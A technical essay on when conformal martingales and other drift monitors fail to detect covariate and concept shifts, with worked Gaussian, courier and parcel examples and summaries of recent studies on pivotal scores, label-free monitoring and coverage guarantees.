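Text is not continuous, so the arguments about paths and slices do not apply to it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, a language model almost surely maps different prompts to different internal vectors. The difference between two prompts' vectors is an analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either for all parameter settings or for almost none. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities.

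Neither result covers single-number outputs such as nonconformity scores. The same reasoning would apply if, for every pair of texts, at least one setting of the parameters gave them different scores. With exact arithmetic, the score would then usually be one-to-one, in which case every shift would change the score's distribution.

Computers round scores, however, and a score stored in 32 bits can take at most about 4.3 billion values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), there are 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, so at most about 0.003% of them can have a score that no other prompt shares. Nikolaou and colleagues also list rounding to fewer bits as one way to create collisions between vectors. Almost any source of short prompts could therefore shift to other possible texts without changing the distribution of scores, although many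 of those texts would be gibberish.

### Existence and coincidence

Exactly invisible shifts are possible for scores from random forests and neural networks on continuous data with a density in two or more dimensions, although Hallberg Szabadváry suggests in *Conformal Blindness* that such shifts may be "rare or even impossible" for most practical scores, including these two. Whether they are rare depends on how the shift arises.

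A shift that happens for reasons unrelated to the score will almost never leave the score's distribution exactly unchanged. In the four-case example, the probability of a score of 5 would have to remain exactly 0.5. The possible shifts there form a three-dimensional space, and an accidental one would have to land exactly on a plane within it. With k score values, k − 1 such equalities must hold, and a continuous score requires infinitely many. An accidental shift can still change the score's distribution so little that it is hard to detect.

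If the score ignores part of the data, a shift can leave the score's distribution exactly unchanged without any coincidence. Suppose the courier also records whether each van is electric, but the score does not use this. If the company replaces its diesel vans with electric ones, and routes and delivery times stay the same, the shift is invisible. More generally, if a data point consists of a part u that determines the score and a part v that the score ignores, any change in the distribution of v given u is invisible. Selecting data to match the old scores, as in the experiment with letters, does not depend on coincidence either.

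## Does the best possible predictive score avoid the problem?

The electric vans go unnoticed because the courier's score ignores the type of van, which suggests that a better score might not miss any shifts. Hallberg Szabadváry examines this possibility in *Conformal Blindness*, using the true conditional density f(y | x) from before the change as the score. This density measures how probable labels near y are at the input x. High values mark typical data points, unlike high values of an error, but this difference doesn't affect the test.

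The conditional density f(y | x) is the best score for prediction in the sense that it gives the smallest *prediction sets* for a given average coverage. Conformal methods also use scores to build these sets. The set for a new input contains every label whose score passes a threshold, and its *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the true label. Suppose the sets must have 90% coverage on average over all inputs. Including the label y at the input x adds to the average size in proportion to how often x occurs, and to the coverage in proportion to how often x occurs times f(y | x). The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore f(y | x), so adding labels in order of density, highest first, until coverage reaches 90% gives the smallest sets.

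Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if the labels are normally distributed around a prediction with constant variance, the best prediction set is an interval centred on that prediction. For classification, "best" depends on the criterion used to measure the size of a set. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) lists ten such criteria, and calls a criterion "probabilistic" if the true conditional probability of the label is always an optimal score under it.

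### The Gaussian construction

Let the old source Q₀ be a bivariate normal distribution. The input has mean μ_X and standard deviation σ_X, the label has mean μ_Y and standard deviation σ_Y, and their correlation is ρ. Given the input x, the label is then normally distributed with mean and variance

m(x) = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)  and  v = (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²

and the score is

f(y | x) = exp( −(y − m(x))² / 2v ) / √(2πv)

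The data point enters this formula only through the size of its residual, y − m(x). Under Q₀, the residual is normal with mean 0 and variance v at every input. If that remains true under the new source Q₁, the score keeps its distribution and the shift is invisible. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore imposes two conditions on Q₁:

1. The mean of the label given x is the same as before, at every x.
2. The variance of the label given x is the same as before.

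Suppose the change moves only the means, to ν_X and ν_Y, and leaves both standard deviations and the correlation as they were. The second condition then holds automatically. In the first, the terms containing x are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

ν_Y − μ_Y = ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(ν_X − μ_X)

The centre of the data can therefore move any distance along the regression line y = m(x), which passes through the old centre with slope ρ(σ_Y/σ_X). For example, the courier could take on much more distant customers, and the vans could need exactly the extra time that the model predicts.

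Any other shift of the means alone is visible because it changes the distribution of the score. If the new centre lies a vertical distance δ above or below the line, every residual moves by δ, and the average squared residual rises from v to v + δ².

### Two simulated shifts

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated both cases. Each stream had 10,000 points centred at (0, 0), followed by 10,000 points with a new centre. Both variances were 1 and the correlation was 1/2, so the regression line was y = x/2 and the residual variance was 0.75.

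In the first stream, the centre moved to (2, 2). The line passes through (2, 1), so the conditional mean rose by 1 at every input. The Simple Jumper's wealth climbed above 10²⁵⁵. In the second stream, the centre moved to (20, 10), which lies on the line. A scatter plot shows two separate clusters, but the histogram of the p-values stayed flat and the wealth kept falling.

The Simple Jumper's wealth normally falls on a stable stream. Its bets are fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1, but a typical path declines because wins and losses multiply. For example, a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the capital. With uniform p-values, capital that stays on ε = 1 or ε = −1 shrinks by about 4.4% per data point in the long run.

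The undetected shift was by far the larger one. The *Mahalanobis distance* D measures how far apart two centres are in standard deviations, taking the correlation into account. Here it splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the residuals:

D² = (ν_X − μ_X)²/σ_X² + δ²/v

For the first shift, D² = 4 + 1/0.75 ≈ 5.33, so D is about 2.3. For the second, D² = 400 + 0, so D is 20. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variances and correlation is D²/2, which gives the following comparison:

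| | Centre moves to (2, 2) | Centre moves to (20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the conditional mean | 1 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.3 | 20 |
| KL divergence computed on the data points | 2.67 nats | 200 nats |
| KL divergence computed on the scores | 0.26 nats | 0 nats |
| Wealth of the Simple Jumper | above 10²⁵⁵ | keeps falling |

A divergence of 200 nats means someone who knew both sources and saw the raw data would typically find the first new point about 10⁸⁷ times more probable under the new source than under the old. Even for the visible shift, only about a tenth of the divergence remains in the scores. The score discards the distribution of the inputs and the sign of the residual.

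### With constant noise, every covariate shift is invisible

The line results from moving only the means. Together, the two conditions require the distribution of labels given inputs to stay the same, but they allow the distribution of inputs to change freely. Suppose the standard deviation of the input rises from 1 to 3 and labels still follow y = x/2 plus noise of variance 0.75. The standard deviation of the label then rises to about 1.73 and the correlation to about 0.87. Both conditions still hold, so this shift is also undetectable.

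The problem also arises without normal distributions. Suppose y = m(x) + e, where the noise e has the same distribution at every input. The conditional density of y is then the density of e evaluated at the residual y − m(x), so the score depends only on e. The inputs can spread out, split into clusters, all become equal to 20, or acquire a trend or a seasonal pattern. As long as the noise terms remain independent draws from one distribution, the scores do too.

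The absolute error |y − m(x)| misses the same shifts if m is the true conditional mean. With a slightly worse predictor, the martingale can detect them. Suppose the forecaster in the simulation had predicted 0.4x instead of 0.5x. Her mean squared error before the change would have been 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the perfect prediction. After the move to (20, 10), the error in her slope would have centred her residuals at 10 − 8 = 2, more than two standard deviations from 0. The martingale would then have had a larger shift in the residuals to detect than in the first simulation.

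Vovk and colleagues observe that monitors based on labels and predictions miss a covariate shift if the prediction algorithm is robust to it. They consider this reasonable, because such a shift gives no reason to retrain.

### Noise that varies with the input

If some inputs are harder to predict than others, the distribution of the density score can change under a covariate shift. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (Laplante, 2026) uses an example where this is easy to calculate. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1. The label is distributed symmetrically around 0, and its absolute value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(x + 1). Labels at x = 1 therefore scatter half as widely as labels at x = 0.

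A third score to compare is the *conditional distribution function* F(y | x), the probability that the label at x is at most y. If the label is continuous, F(y | x) is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, because a label has a 30% chance of falling in the lowest 30% of its own distribution, whatever that distribution is. The three scores behave as follows:

| Score | Distribution at x = 0 | Distribution at x = 1 |
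|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | exponential with mean 1 | exponential with mean 1/2 |
| Conditional density f(y \| x) | uniform between 0 and 1/2 | uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Distribution function F(y \| x) | uniform between 0 and 1 | uniform between 0 and 1 |

Suppose all inputs move to x = 1. The share of density scores above 1/2 rises from 31% to 50%, and the share of absolute errors above 1 falls from 23% to 14%. A gambler can profit from either change, but the distribution of F(y | x) stays the same.

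In this example, every covariate shift that keeps x between 0 and 1 changes the distribution of the density score. The logarithm of the score is log((x + 1)/2) plus a random term whose distribution is known and does not depend on x. Removing the effect of that term, which is called deconvolution, recovers the distribution of x from the distribution of the scores. This works because the noise level is different at every x. If the spread of a courier's delivery times depended on the hour but not on the distance, and the noise otherwise had the same shape everywhere, a change in the hours could change the distribution of the density score, but a change in the distances at each hour would not.

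*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which ranks values of F(y | x) as estimated by a model. In the experiments, the model was a neural network that predicts a normal distribution for each input. PITMonitor detected an abrupt change affecting all inputs in 96.2% of 10,000 simulated streams, after 77 data points on average, and raised a false alarm before the change in the other 3.8%. Farran designed it to detect changes in *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. If the model's distribution is correct at every input, a covariate shift does not change calibration, so PITMonitor cannot detect it. PITMonitor may detect the shift if the model is wrong at the inputs that become more common.

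### Equal coverage at every input

Using F(y | x) as the score gives prediction sets *conditional coverage*, meaning that a 90% set has 90% coverage at every input. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over the inputs, so a 90% set might cover 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible source without producing uselessly large sets, but many methods try to come close.

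Laplante calls a score *pivotal* if its distribution is the same at every input, and proves that, for independent draws from one source, a score achieves conditional coverage if and only if it is pivotal. Conditional coverage here means that the coverage at almost every input equals the average coverage, at all levels and for all sample sizes.

A pivotal score cannot reveal a covariate shift. The probability that such a score is at most t, given the input, is the same for every input. Call it G(t). A covariate shift does not change this probability at any input, so its average over the new inputs is also G(t), and the score has the same distribution as before the shift.

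The converse holds as well, by an argument that is not in the literature cited here. Suppose a score misses every covariate shift. One such shift keeps only the inputs in some region B, where B can be any region that occurs with positive probability. Since this shift is invisible, the scores in B must have the same distribution as the scores overall. This is true for every B, so the score is pivotal. For a fixed score and independent data, three properties therefore coincide, apart from inputs that never occurred before the change:

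- The score has the same distribution at every input.
- Prediction sets built from the score have equal coverage at every input, at every level.
- No conformal martingale based on the score can detect a covariate shift.

If new kinds of inputs appear, the score must have the same distribution at those inputs too. This condition holds in the Gaussian simulation because the forecaster's formula for the conditional density is correct even at x = 20. A trained model has no data from such a region and may well be wrong there.

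The score that gives the smallest prediction sets does not always give equal coverage at every input, so the best predictive score is not always pivotal. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, points out that using a single density threshold for all inputs makes coverage vary with x, even if the density is exactly right. In Laplante's example, the threshold that gives 90% coverage on average gives 85.6% at x = 0 and 92.8% at x = 1. The sets average 3.16 in length, compared with 3.19 for sets that cover exactly 90% at every input. Ohn also describes a score that equalises coverage, which is the probability, given x, of labels with a higher density than y. This score is uniformly distributed at every input, so switching to it from the density would raise coverage at x = 0, the hardest input, from 85.6% to 90%, but would leave the monitor unable to detect any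 covariate shift.

Equal coverage at only one level can leave a covariate shift detectable. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) requires only one common threshold that the score exceeds with the same probability at every input. *Conformalized quantile regression* meets this requirement if its estimates are exact. It estimates a lower and an upper limit for the label at each input, and the score is how far the label falls outside them, or a negative number if it falls inside. With exact 90% limits in Laplante's example, 10% of labels fall outside at every input. But those labels miss the limits by an average of 1 at x = 0 and 1/2 at x = 1, so a martingale can still detect the shift from the sizes of the scores.

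Real scores are at best approximately pivotal. When they are, a covariate shift changes their distribution only slightly. Let d(x) be the largest difference, over all t, between the probability that a score at x is at most t and the same probability over all inputs. Laplante proves that the coverage at x differs from the average coverage by at most d(x), at any level. Similarly, for any t, a covariate shift can change the probability that a score is at most t by no more than the average of d(x) over the new inputs. For example, if d(x) is at most 0.02 everywhere, the share of scores above the old median stays between 48% and 52%.

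Laplante's method converts any score into a nearly pivotal one by estimating the score's distribution at each input. The better such methods work, the harder it is for a martingale based on the converted score to detect shifts in the distribution of the inputs.

### Prediction and detection need different scores

Hallberg Szabadváry contrasts the *predictive oracle*, the true conditional density, with the *detection oracle*, the likelihood ratio between the new source and the old. Each is ideal for its own task. Prediction compares the possible labels at a given input, and how often that input occurs is irrelevant because it has already arrived. Detecting a change means comparing whole data points by how much more probable they have become, and the frequency of the inputs may be all that matters.

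In a covariate shift, it is all that matters. Both sources have the same conditional density, which cancels:

q₁(x, y)/q₀(x, y) = q₁(x) f(y | x) / ( q₀(x) f(y | x) ) = q₁(x)/q₀(x)

The ideal detection score is therefore a function of the input alone, whereas a pivotal predictive score is statistically independent of the input. In the simulated move to (20, 10), the log-likelihood ratio is 20x − 200. Ranking the data by x would reveal the change quickly, since the old inputs lie around 0 and the new ones around 20. But x is useless as a score for prediction because it gives every label the same score at a given input, so the prediction set would contain either all labels or none.

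Vovk and colleagues found a similar contrast with ordinary scores in wine data. After the data switched from white wines to red, they counted how many red wines the Simple Jumper needed for its wealth to reach 100. The median over 1,000 repetitions was 70 with the signed error of a random forest, 199 with a distribution function estimated from the forest's trees and 222 with the absolute error. It was 29 with the distance from a wine's measurements to the nearest wine in the training set, which was the fastest of the ten scores they compared. This distance uses neither the quality grade nor a prediction of it.

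## Can the relation between inputs and labels change without changing the scores?

A covariate shift can go undetected without making any prediction wrong, because the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. A concept shift can also go undetected, even though it changes that relation and usually the best prediction.

To see when, suppose the inputs keep their distribution. Let G(t | x) be the probability that a data point with input x has a score of at most t before the change, and H(t | x) the same probability after it. With a fixed score and independent data, the concept shift is invisible if

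E[ H(t | x) − G(t | x) ] = 0 for every number t

where the average runs over the inputs. The difference can be zero at every single input, although the labels there have changed. It can also be positive at some inputs and negative at others, as long as it cancels on average. None of the three examples below comes from the literature, and all of them use invented numbers.

### Errors that change direction but not size

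Half of a courier's deliveries go north of the depot and half go south, in random order. The forecast m(x) is correct on average at every address, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 10 minutes. Then the city changes its traffic lights. Errors are as large as before, but now every van going north is late and every van going south is early. If x is positive in the north and negative in the south, the label changes from y = m(x) + ε to

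y = m(x) + sign(x) · |ε|

The absolute error is |ε| at every address both before and after the change, so a martingale that uses it cannot detect the change. The same is true of a martingale that uses the old conditional density, the best predictive score, because that density depends only on the size of the error.

The signed error y − m(x) doesn't reveal the change either. Before the change, it follows a normal distribution. Afterwards, the errors for northern deliveries come from the upper half of that distribution and those for southern deliveries from the lower half. Since there are equally many of each, the overall distribution of errors stays the same. The old distribution function F(y | x) fails to reveal the shift for the same reason, so Farran's PITMonitor would not detect it, although the forecast distribution is now wrong at every address.

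The average size of a normal error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the best prediction is now 8 minutes later in the north and 8 minutes earlier in the south. The old forecast's mean squared error is still σ², but retraining could reduce it to σ²(1 − 2/π), or about 0.36σ².

| | Before | After, old forecast | After, retrained forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the north | 0 | 8 minutes late | 0 |
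| Average error in the south | 0 | 8 minutes early | 0 |
| Mean squared error (minutes²) | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Length of a 90% prediction interval | 33 minutes | 33 minutes | 16 minutes |

The old intervals still contain 90% of arrival times in both the north and the south. But they are twice as long as necessary, because vans no longer arrive during half of each interval.

An operator who watches only the average error, the mean squared error and the coverage over all deliveries would miss the change, but a plot of signed errors against addresses would show it, and customers in the north would notice that their vans are always late. Someone who knew what to look for would need only seven deliveries to detect it. Each error in the expected direction is twice as probable under the new source as under the old, so seven of them are 2⁷ = 128 times as probable.

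For the signed error, the cancellation depends on the equal split between north and south and on the random order of deliveries. If 60% of deliveries went north, 60% of errors would be positive after the change, and a gambler making the best possible bets would reach a wealth of 100 after about 230 deliveries. If the vans went north every morning and south every afternoon, late arrivals would come in runs, which she could bet on. With the absolute error, she would miss the shift in all these cases.

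Hallberg Szabadváry simulated a related loss of direction, using the old conditional density as the score. Before the change, inputs and labels were normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so the best prediction was 0.8x. The three intended new sources were centred at (5, 5), (10, 10) and (9, −2), and the martingale's wealth exceeded 10³⁰⁸ on each. For each one, Hallberg Szabadváry constructed the closest invisible source. It takes the inputs from the intended source and the sizes of the errors from the old one, then draws each error's sign with the probability that sign would have under the intended source, given the error's size. The martingale never raised an alarm on these three streams.

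Making the concept shift invisible removes most of it for the source centred at (9, −2). At x = 9, the old forecast is 7.2, so the intended labels lie 9.2 below it on average. In the invisible version, about 98% of labels still lie below the forecast, but only by about 0.48 on average, because the errors cannot be larger than before. If the distribution of error sizes stays the same at every input, the best prediction can move by at most the average size of the old errors, which is how far it moves in the courier's shift.

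Monitors that track a model's error rate can also miss changes in P(y | x). Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022) point out in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* that such a change can leave the error rate the same even though retraining would improve the predictions. They propose monitoring the gradient of the log-likelihood, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to fit each data point better. For a linear forecast with normal errors, the gradient's slope component is proportional to the error times x. In the courier example, this product averages zero before the change and is never negative after it.

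Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on 196,587 credit card accounts from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They trained two models on data from 2003 to 2005 to predict which customers would default. Their monitor signalled a change consistently from about March 2007. A monitor based on a moving average of the classification error did so only from about January 2008, ten months later, once the change had affected the error rate.

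### Two classes that exchange their scores

In classification, the scores may not show which class has the errors. The courier's depot now has a classifier that uses a photograph to tell whether a parcel contains medicine or groceries. The two kinds are equally common and arrive in random order. Medicine travels on the left belt, next to a lamp, and groceries on the darker right belt. The score is again 1 minus the probability the classifier gives the true class. The prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 40%, so the true class is missing whenever the score is above 0.6.

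A technician moves the lamp to the right belt, and this happens to exchange the score distributions of the two classes exactly:

| Score | Medicine before | Groceries before | All before | Medicine after | Groceries after | All after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| above 0.2, up to 0.6 | 17% | 33% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| above 0.6 (missed) | 3% | 17% | 10% | 17% | 3% | 10% |

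The lamp changes how each kind of parcel looks, which also changes P(y | x). A dark photograph used to suggest groceries and now suggests medicine. The martingale does not detect this change because it ranks all scores together, and their distribution is the same before and after.

Coverage is 97% for medicine and 83% for groceries before the change, and 83% for medicine and 97% for groceries after it. The sets miss 100 of 1,000 parcels both before and after, but the number of missed medicine parcels rises from 15 to 85. A pharmacy would soon complain, but the depot's overall figures would not explain why. Whether the change does harm depends on whether a missed medicine parcel is worse than a missed grocery parcel, and the score contains no information about that.

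The exchange is invisible only because the classes are equally common. Let π be the share of medicine, and let G₁(t) and G₂(t) be the probabilities that a medicine parcel and a grocery parcel have a score of at most t before the change. After the exchange, the probability for all parcels together has changed by

(2π − 1) · (G₂(t) − G₁(t))

If the two classes have different score distributions, this is zero for every t only when π = 1/2. The next table covers other values of π. Its last column shows roughly how many parcels a gambler would need to reach a wealth of 100 by making the best possible bets on the three score ranges, if the change comes after a long stable period.

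| Share of medicine | Overall coverage before | Overall coverage after | Parcels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 510 |
| 90% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 28 |

With shares of 90% and 10%, the exchange is easy to detect, but other changes can still cancel. A small improvement in the common class can hide a large deterioration in the rare one. If the miss rate for medicine fell from 3% to 2% and the miss rate for groceries rose from 17% to 26%, overall coverage would stay at 95.6%. The shift would be invisible only if the changes balanced in this 9-to-1 ratio at every score, not just at the threshold of 0.6.

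In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry warns that even the most efficient predictive model may miss "semantic inversions" that follow the level sets of its score. The lamp causes such a shift, in which medicine and grocery parcels with the same score replace each other. Separate martingales for the two classes would not have this problem, since each would compare parcels only with others of the same class.

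### Scores computed from inputs alone

Both examples so far use scores that require the true label. In many applications the label comes too late or never. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) says that a common practice in such cases is to monitor a number computed from each input, such as a classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. In the paper's own framework, the number might be the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when those probabilities are close to equal.

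Suppose a classifier sorts parcels into damaged and intact with 95% accuracy. The depot then reverses its codes, so that 1 means intact and 0 means damaged, without telling the engineers who run the classifier. The parcels and their photographs are the same as before, but every label is reversed, so accuracy falls to 5%.

The reversal does not change the classifier's confidence for any parcel, so every score is the same as it would have been without the reversal. With the same random tie-breaking, the p-values and the wealth are also the same. In the first two examples, individual scores changed or could have changed, and only their distribution stayed the same. The staff at the next depot, who act on the predictions, would notice almost immediately that the intact parcels are in the wrong pile. If the engineers received the true labels and used 1 minus the probability of the true class as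 the score, the best possible bets would need only about two parcels to detect the reversal.

The general reason is the same as for the electric vans, except that here the score ignores the label. A change only in P(y | x) does not affect the distribution of x, so it does not affect the distribution of any function of x.

This also holds when the score changes over time or the data are dependent. If the joint distribution of all the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them alone. A pure concept shift therefore does not change the distribution of the scores, even if engineers use many features, combine several scores or retrain the score after every input. The exception is a score that uses new labels, for example because the engineers retrain the classifier on them.

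A better betting strategy cannot help either. Liu and colleagues divide a gambler's capital among strategies that start at different times, so that one always starts shortly after a shift. After 4,000 to 8,000 data points without a change, their monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales. Its p-values come from comparing each score with a fixed reference dataset, and under a pure concept shift they behave exactly as before. Liu and colleagues accurately describe such scores as a way to detect shifts in the inputs.

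A user who wants to detect both covariate shift and concept shift needs a different score for each. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) trains models so that a conformal martingale finds no shift in their internal representations. For covariate shift, it uses a score that measures how well each encoded input fits the earlier ones, and for concept shift it uses a score that depends on the label.

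### Monitoring loans and payments without labels

A bank may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and a payment company may wait 30 to 180 days for confirmation of fraud. Two studies from 2026 examine what monitors can detect before these labels arrive. Their monitors compare summary statistics with fixed thresholds rather than using conformal martingales, but the argument about functions of x also applies to them.

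*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) used 1.37 million loans that the company Lending Club issued between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans estimated each borrower's risk of default. Four monitors then compared each of the ten following years with 2008, tracking the distribution of the predicted risks, the distributions of inputs such as income and loan amount, the entropy of the predictions and the model's confidence.

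To simulate a concept shift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans and left the inputs unchanged. The share of reversed outcomes rose from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. In all ten years, all four statistics were identical to those without the reversals. In a second comparison, Solozobov added random noise to three of the inputs, once with the original outcomes and once with up to 20% of them reversed. The noise changed the statistics considerably, but the reversals again had no effect.

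These zeros were guaranteed, because no monitor received the outcomes. Solozobov explains them with the same argument about functions of x and presents them as a check that no labels had leaked into the monitors. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012, even in the unaltered data. An operator would have seen constant alarms but could not have told from them whether a quarter of the outcomes had been reversed.

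Solozobov describes Hallberg Szabadváry's *Conformal Blindness* as a formal treatment of this situation, in which the inputs keep their distribution but their relation to the labels changes. The definition of an invisible shift covers that case, but Hallberg Szabadváry constructs the opposite shift, in which the inputs move far away and the relation stays the same.

The companion study, Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used 590,540 online payments from a period of 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days and ran three kinds of monitors on the next five periods of 30 days, in four versions of the data:

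| Version of the data | Periods in which the monitors' combined result differed from the unaltered data | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

F1 combines the share of a fraud detector's warnings that are correct with the share of frauds it finds, and is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 fell the most in the version where the monitors did not react.

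The size of that fall is less informative than it looks. The model was poor from the start, with an F1 of 0.133 in its first 30 days. The relabelling also changed how common fraud was, so this was not purely a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In the last period, the share of frauds dropped from 3.4% to 0.2%, a factor of 17, and F1 dropped by about the same factor. F1 would fall by roughly this much even if the detector issued the same warnings as before, because there are fewer frauds left to find. The monitors' failure does not depend on any of this, since the inputs were identical.

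As a possible remedy, Solozobov suggests monitoring how often several models disagree, and rates this as moderately sensitive to concept shifts. This conflicts with Solozobov's own argument if none of the models is retrained. Each model's prediction is then a fixed function of x, so whether two models disagree depends only on x, and a pure concept shift cannot change how often they disagree. Disagreement can reveal such a shift only if at least one model has learned from labels that arrived after it.

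### A simulated change in behaviour

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a concept shift by changing one specific relation, a less crude method than reversing labels at random. They used a survey about mental health in technology companies to train a classifier that predicts whether a respondent had sought treatment. They also fitted equations describing how each answer depends on others, which let them generate artificial respondents.

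Lafrance and colleagues simulated a scenario in which employees whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek treatment, perhaps because they try to help themselves. They weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, to half its original strength, and generated 500 respondents at each step. The distribution of the inputs stayed the same because no other answer depended on treatment. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

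The monitors gave no usable warning. One set of tests compared the distributions of work interference and treatment, the two variables directly involved, with the original data. Of these 42 tests, one gave a p-value of 0.004, for treatment at step 12, but a value that low can easily arise by chance among 42 tests. A second monitor measured the largest change in any of the 22 inputs. It exceeded its alert threshold in 14 of the 21 samples, starting at step 2, but the alerts had no clear connection to how far the link had weakened. A third, which tracked how well a few combined variables could reconstruct the inputs, never raised an alert. None of the monitors was a martingale with a guaranteed false-alarm level.

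A conformal martingale with a suitable score could detect this shift. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, so it gave the true class a low probability more often, and the distribution of a score based on that probability would change. But the labels needed to compute the score may not arrive in time. Lafrance and colleagues simulated an alarm that goes off when precision drops by more than 0.05, with 300 respondents a day. The alarm first went off at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it had not gone off when the simulation ended after about five weeks.

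## Do predictions stay valid, and how much harm can stay hidden?

Prediction sets that use the monitor's own score keep their marginal coverage at every level under an invisible shift. For example, a 90% set still contains the true label in 90% of cases.

Prediction sets stay valid after an invisible shift because they depend on the same p-values as the martingale. For a new input, conformal prediction computes the p-value the data point would have with each possible label and keeps the labels whose p-values are above ε, the allowed share of misses. The set misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at most ε, and the martingale uses this same p-value once the label arrives. After an invisible shift, the p-value is still uniform, so the probability of a miss is still ε. The p-values also remain independent, so misses do not start to cluster. In 1,000 deliveries with 90% sets,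 the number of misses still has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

Many users instead compute one threshold q from a calibration set and keep every label whose score is at most q. Coverage after a shift is F₁(q), the new score distribution evaluated at the old threshold, as in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). If the shift is invisible, F₁(q) equals F₀(q), the coverage before the shift. If F₁ and F₀ differ by at most 0.02 everywhere, coverage changes by at most two percentage points.

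Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on the loss of coverage that does not require independent data. They swap the new data point with an earlier one and measure the total variation distance between the distributions of the score sequence before and after the swap. The loss of coverage is at most the average of this distance over the earlier points. They stress that the bound depends on the scores and not on the raw data. In Hallberg Szabadváry's simulated move to (20, 10), the two clusters hardly overlap, so the same bound computed on raw data would allow coverage to fall by almost 100 percentage points, but computed on the scores it is zero. After the visible move to (2, 2), by contrast, unchanged 90% intervals would contain only about 69% of labels.

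The guarantee does not cover prediction sets that use a different score from the monitor's. When the depot reversed its codes for damaged and intact parcels, a monitor of the classifier's confidence detected no change, but sets based on the probability of the true class would have lost most of their coverage. Misses can also move from one group to another without changing marginal coverage, as they did when medicine and groceries exchanged their scores. If overall coverage is 90%, a group that makes up 10% of the data could have no coverage.

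### Does the martingale test for harm?

In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that conformal martingales test only for "A-harmful" shifts, which disturb the uniformity of the p-values and "by extension, the predictive guarantees". If so, the blind spot is partly an advantage, because the monitor ignores changes that do not matter to the predictions.

For a fixed continuous score and independent data, the claim is correct if "harm" means a change in coverage at some level. With a large calibration set, the threshold for coverage u is the score below which a share u of the old scores lie. If coverage after the shift is still u for every u, the new score distribution F₁ equals the old one, F₀, and the shift is invisible. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, define the *total coverage gap* as the absolute change in coverage,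 averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. With a large calibration set, this gap is zero exactly when the shift is invisible.

Users care about less than this, however. Suppose the courier uses only 90% intervals, and errors below the old median shrink to a tenth of their size while larger errors stay the same. Coverage at 90% does not change, but the p-values above 1/2 cluster near 1, and a gambler can soon profit from that. The martingale would raise an alarm even though the change only makes intervals with nominal coverage below 50% too wide, and the courier doesn't use those.

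The martingale can also gain when coverage is exact at every level. This happens in the stream of mirrored pairs described earlier, where each p-value is uniform but depends on the one before it. Prinster and colleagues give an example with three observations and weighted p-values, which count some earlier scores more than others. Each p-value is exactly uniform on its own, but when the second is below 1/2, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A gambler who bets only then has an expected gain of 8.3% on the bet. The researchers found the example while correcting an earlier version of their theorem that had overlooked such dependence.

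The larger problem with the "A-harmful" reading is that coverage is only one measure of how good a prediction is. A shift that doesn't harm coverage can still make the predictions worse for all their intended uses.

### Losses that depend only on the score

A *loss* measures how bad a prediction turned out to be. If the loss depends only on the score, an invisible shift cannot change its distribution. Its average stays the same, and so does how often it exceeds any given limit.

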